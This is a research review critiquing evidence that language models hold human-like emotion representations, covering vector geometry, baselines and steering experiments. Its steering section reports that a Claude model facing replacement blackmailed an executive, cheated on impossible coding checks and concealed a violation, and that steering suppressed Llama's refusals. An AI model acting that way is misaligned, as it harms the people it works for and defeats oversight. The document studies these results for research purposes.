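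But the distances between emotions were far from two-dimensional. For Gemma, the effective number of dimensions was about 17, close to the maximum of 19 for 20 emotions, so the emotions were almost equally far apart. With that many effective dimensions, the largest two can hold at most about 21% of the variance, and a good match on the two-dimensional map covers no more than that.

Valence and arousal also barely separate fear from anger, since both are unpleasant and intense. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted their vectors into ten clusters and found separate groups for joy, sadness and anger. But they judged these groups by intuition rather than against data on which emotions people find similar. Hollowell found similar groups in Gemma 2, but about a third of the assignments changed when the clustering algorithm started from a different random state.

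Finer distinctions may be weaker still, since fear-related vectors in Gemma 2 activate most strongly on much the same text. Hollowell looked up the 20 passages that most strongly activated each of 16 such vectors. The 320 results contained only 72 distinct activation peaks, and many of the passages described bodily reactions such as a racing heart. The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20 passages, which is reasonable for near-synonyms, but those for "on edge" and "unnerved" also shared 19.

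### What the words of the stories supply

Claude wrote all the stories in the first two rows of the table, and it learned how to write about emotions from people. If Claude describes scared and frightened characters in the same words, any system that processes the stories will give the two emotions similar vectors. So part of the human-like geometry could be in the stories before the model under study processes them.

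Hollowell measured this with static embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. These vectors do not depend on context or word order. Hollowell averaged them over the same stories and built 171 emotion vectors the same way as before.

| Measure | Static embeddings | Layer 31 of Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
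| Variance held by the first two components | 23% and 15% | 27% and 13% |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A list of the words in each story, without information about who did what to whom, is enough to give a valence correlation of 0.48, and the network's layers raise it to 0.72. For arousal, the words alone give almost no correlation. The arousal result is therefore better evidence of something the network computes, although it is less stable than the valence result, which is easier to explain by word choice.

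Comparing the two full arrangements hides this difference. Hollowell compared the table of cosines from the static embeddings with the one from layer 31 and got a similarity score of 0.88. Someone who saw only that score would conclude that the layers barely change the geometry, although one of its two supposedly human dimensions is nearly absent in the static embeddings.

Hollowell also checked whether the geometry appears in text that Claude did not write. For every pair of emotion vectors, Hollowell measured how strongly a passage's words activated each one and correlated the two sets of activations across 831,703 tokens. The resulting table matched the table of cosines between the vectors at 0.907. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations h, the correlation between two vectors' activations is

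$$\frac{v_i^\top\Sigma v_j}{\sqrt{(v_i^\top\Sigma v_i)(v_j^\top\Sigma v_j)}}$$

and when activations vary equally in every direction, this is exactly the cosine between the vectors. The match would then be perfect for any vectors and any text. Real activations don't vary equally, so 0.907 is not automatic, but a fair baseline would be a set of random vectors with the same cosines among themselves.

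Choi and Weber and Sun and colleagues used Reddit comments, which avoids the problem of stories written by a model. The structure is still in the texts, though, because people chose the words. This doesn't count against the claim that a model has learned the human arrangement of emotions, since it could have learned that arrangement from human writing. But if the vectors come from texts that already have the arrangement, a match with people can't show how much of it the model would apply to a text without the words people chose.

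Sofroniew and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, in which a user says how much Tylenol they took for back pain. They changed only the number between versions, and activation of the fear-related vectors changed with how dangerous the dose was. In a related example, the difference between a safe and a dangerous dose was largest in the later layers, where the model has combined the number with its context. A static baseline could hardly reproduce this, because "1" and "8" are not frightening by themselves. Tests like this provide little evidence about the circumplex, but they are better evidence that a vector tracks the meaning of a situation than another correlation with valence would be.

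### What the shuffling tests assume

Hollowell tested the two human correlations by shuffling the emotion labels 5,000 times. No shuffle gave a correlation as high as the real one for either axis, so each p-value is about 0.0002. This rules out the possibility that the first component is unrelated to valence. However, the static embeddings would also pass this test, since their correlation of 0.48 across 45 words has a p-value of about 0.001. The test therefore cannot show whether the model computes the valence structure or the static embeddings already contain it, and the embedding baseline is the more demanding comparison.

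The words are also not exchangeable, because some are near-synonyms, such as "afraid" and "scared". If the 45 words formed only ten independent families, correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 would have p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03, roughly a hundred times larger than those from the shuffle.

Choi and Weber tested how well their two-dimensional map fit human ratings by shuffling its labels 2,000 times. The fit was significant at 36 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral-7B's 32. On average, about two layers per model would be significant by chance. Here too, a map could pass the test just by separating pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

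### What steering shows

Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Unlike a correlation between distances, it can show that a direction affects behaviour.

In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's AI assistant. It learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 22% of trials. This rose to 72% when the "desperate" vector was added at 5% of the usual size of the activations, and fell to 0% with the "calm" vector at the same strength. In another test, the model had to write code to pass impossible checks. It cheated about 5% of the time with desperation strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time with it strongly increased.

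The vectors also affected which activities the model said it preferred. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding the "hostile" vector made it less likely. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the vector's normal activation predicted the model's preferences. This is good evidence that the directions affect the model's choices.

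Steering depends on where the vectors point, which a comparison of distances ignores, so the steering result is not evidence that the human-like arrangement matters. Rotating all 171 vectors together would leave both correlations with the human data unchanged. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, randomly rotated vectors would be almost at right angles to the originals, and we would have no reason to expect that adding them would produce desperate behaviour.

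Sofroniew and colleagues built two sets of emotion vectors for Claude, one for the present speaker in a conversation and one for the other speaker. The two sets were nearly orthogonal to each other, but the pairwise cosines within each set were very similar. A comparison with human similarity judgements would therefore give both sets nearly the same score, although they represent different speakers' emotions.

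Valence and arousal, the two dimensions that match people, also seem to explain little of how the emotion vectors affect blackmail. Both the "happy" and the "sad" vector lowered the rate of blackmail, so valence doesn't predict the effect. Arousal better predicts the effects of "desperate" and "calm", but suppressing nervousness, a high-arousal state, raised the rate, apparently because the model had fewer doubts about what it was doing.

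A direct test would remove the valence and arousal components from each vector and steer the model with the remainder. If the "desperate" vector still increased blackmail just as much, the geometry that resembles human ratings would not be what drives the behaviour. A stronger test would change how the representations are arranged and measure the consequences, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did when they trained vision models on human similarity judgements.

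### Other explanations for steering effects

Any large enough change to a model's activations may disrupt it, so the effect of a vector has to exceed that of a comparable change in a random direction. Khan and colleagues made this comparison by removing the space spanned by their eight emotion vectors from the two Qwen models and testing whether the models could still tell positive tweets from negative ones. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger, but by less than one point when they removed a random space with the same number of dimensions.

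But activations are much larger along the emotion directions than along random ones, so removing the emotion space changed the activations at least six times as much as removing a random space. When Khan and colleagues scaled the removal so that both changes were equally large, removing the emotion space lowered scores by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing the random one. On sentences from film reviews, the difference was about 0.6 points and not significant after correction for multiple tests. The emotion vectors also overlap heavily with the direction that separates positive from negative text in general, so the remaining effect may have little to do with emotion specifically.

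This result comes from very small models on one task and doesn't refute the large effects in Claude. But it shows that a feature can be easy to read from a model without contributing much to its output. A classifier given only the eight emotion scores identified a tweet's sentiment with 89% and 91% accuracy, not far below the accuracy of one given all the activations.

Steering can also change a model's behaviour by making certain words more probable, without changing anything like a state of mind. Sun and colleagues found that raising arousal in Llama 3.1-8B cut its refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%, whereas random directions had no systematic effect. They suggest that words typical of refusal, such as "sorry" and "can't", lie in a different part of the valence–arousal plane from words typical of compliance, such as "sure". If so, moving the activations makes one group more probable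 because of its emotional tone, and once the model has written "sure", the rest of the answer follows.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes a more general alternative. The model may represent situations, such as an agent running out of options, and continue them as its training texts do. People describe that situation as desperate, so a vector built from stories about desperation would partly capture it. Steering would then work because the vector is correlated with the model's representation of the situation, even if the model had no representation of desperation as an emotion.

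Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Peiris points out that Claude, when steered towards desperation, cheated on the coding task without sounding desperate, and that in a later model the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented a wrong proof. Neither observation decides between the accounts, because people can also be calmly desperate, or satisfied with a wrong proof. Peiris's proposed experiments are more useful. When Anthropic analysed episodes in which the later model concealed a violation, it reported other internal features but not the emotion vectors. If those features were strongly active while the emotion vectors stayed flat, the structure that matters for concealment would lie outside the space of emotions. A similar comparison for cheating could show whether features representing the situation become active before the "desperate" vector does.

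### Broader claims about human-like concepts

Similar questions arise for claims beyond emotion. Xu and colleagues conclude from experiments with LLaMA3-70B that human-like conceptual representations can emerge from language prediction alone. They compared the model with older word vectors on three kinds of human data. The table gives results for FastText, which has one fixed vector per word, and for vectors that distinguish a word's senses.

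| Test | FastText | Sense vectors | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with similarity ratings (SimLex-999) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Odd-one-out choices predicted (THINGS) | 43.5% | 49.7% | 52.4% |
| Objects placed in the right category | 77.9% | 85.1% | 90.6% |

The size of the advance depends on the test. On the odd-one-out choices, random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 67.7%. LLaMA3-70B covers 56% of that range and the sense vectors cover 48%, so a much simpler system already achieves most of the match. The gain on similarity ratings is far larger, but the language model received a definition of each concept, while FastText received only the word. A baseline like Hollowell's, which averages static vectors over the words of the definition, would show how much of the gain comes from the definitions.

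Xu and colleagues also tested finer distinctions than the emotion studies did. They used the model's vectors to predict how people rate the members of a category on one feature, such as the speed of different animals. The median correlation across 52 combinations of category and feature was 0.82. A model that only separated animals from tools would fail this test. The largest gaps between the model and people were in colour and texture. Emotion calls for more caution, because *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* reports that models differed most from people on animacy, emotion and socialness.

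The link to behaviour is weaker than in the emotion study. Models whose arrangement of concepts was closer to LLaMA3-70B's did better on language and reasoning tests, but larger models tend to do better on both. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that language models do not necessarily use these representations when generating ordinary text.

*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower set of items, 360 photographs of rocks, so the difference between living and non-living things can't produce the match. The researchers asked several models that accept images to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs, and turned the ratings into an eight-dimensional space. They then rotated this space to fit the human one and reported a correlation for each dimension.

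| Dimension | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Red or green hue | 0.32 | 0.75 |

With 360 items and eight dimensions, unrelated spaces would give correlations of only about 0.15 after the rotation, so chance is not a concern. Reporting the dimensions separately reveals GPT-4o's weakness on hue, which a single average score would have hidden. Its hue correlation rose to 0.80 when its space had ten dimensions instead of eight, so it did have the hue information, but in dimensions that affected its ratings less. An ordinary image classifier also matched people well on lightness, shininess and grain size, which suggests that matching people on these dimensions doesn't require language or anything especially human-like.

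Sanders and colleagues then tested whether the arrangement itself is useful. They used the distances in a standard model of how people sort items into categories to predict which rocks volunteers would confuse. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted the volunteers' choices better than a space built from human similarity ratings, perhaps because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which made the human space noisy. The emotion studies lack this kind of test of the geometry. But the distances came from the models' answers rather than their activations, and the predicted behaviour was people's. The result shows that these models can report human-like similarities, but not how they represent rocks internally or whether they use the same distances when they classify them.

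### Which evidence supports which claim

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by stating exactly how strong a claim they are making. The table lists claims from weaker to stronger, though the order isn't strict because a model can use a feature that people don't share.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | The emotion vectors so far |
|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable | A readout that works on new texts and does better than random directions and static word vectors | Strong for valence and for broad families of emotion |
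| The arrangement matches people's beyond a suitable null | A match that exceeds what word choice, layer search and groups of near-synonyms would produce | Good for valence, although word choice supplies part of it; mixed for arousal |
| The model and people use the same features to tell items apart | Agreement within groups of similar items, on items that separate the proposed features from their rivals | Little evidence, especially among unpleasant emotions |
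| The model uses the feature | Steering and removal that change behaviour more than equally large random changes, with checks on rival explanations such as word choice | Strong effects of the directions in Claude, but no agreement on what they represent; weak effects in small Qwen models |
| The model has the same concept | The evidence above, plus similar inferences and, on some theories, similar links to the world | Open, and not something the original study claims |
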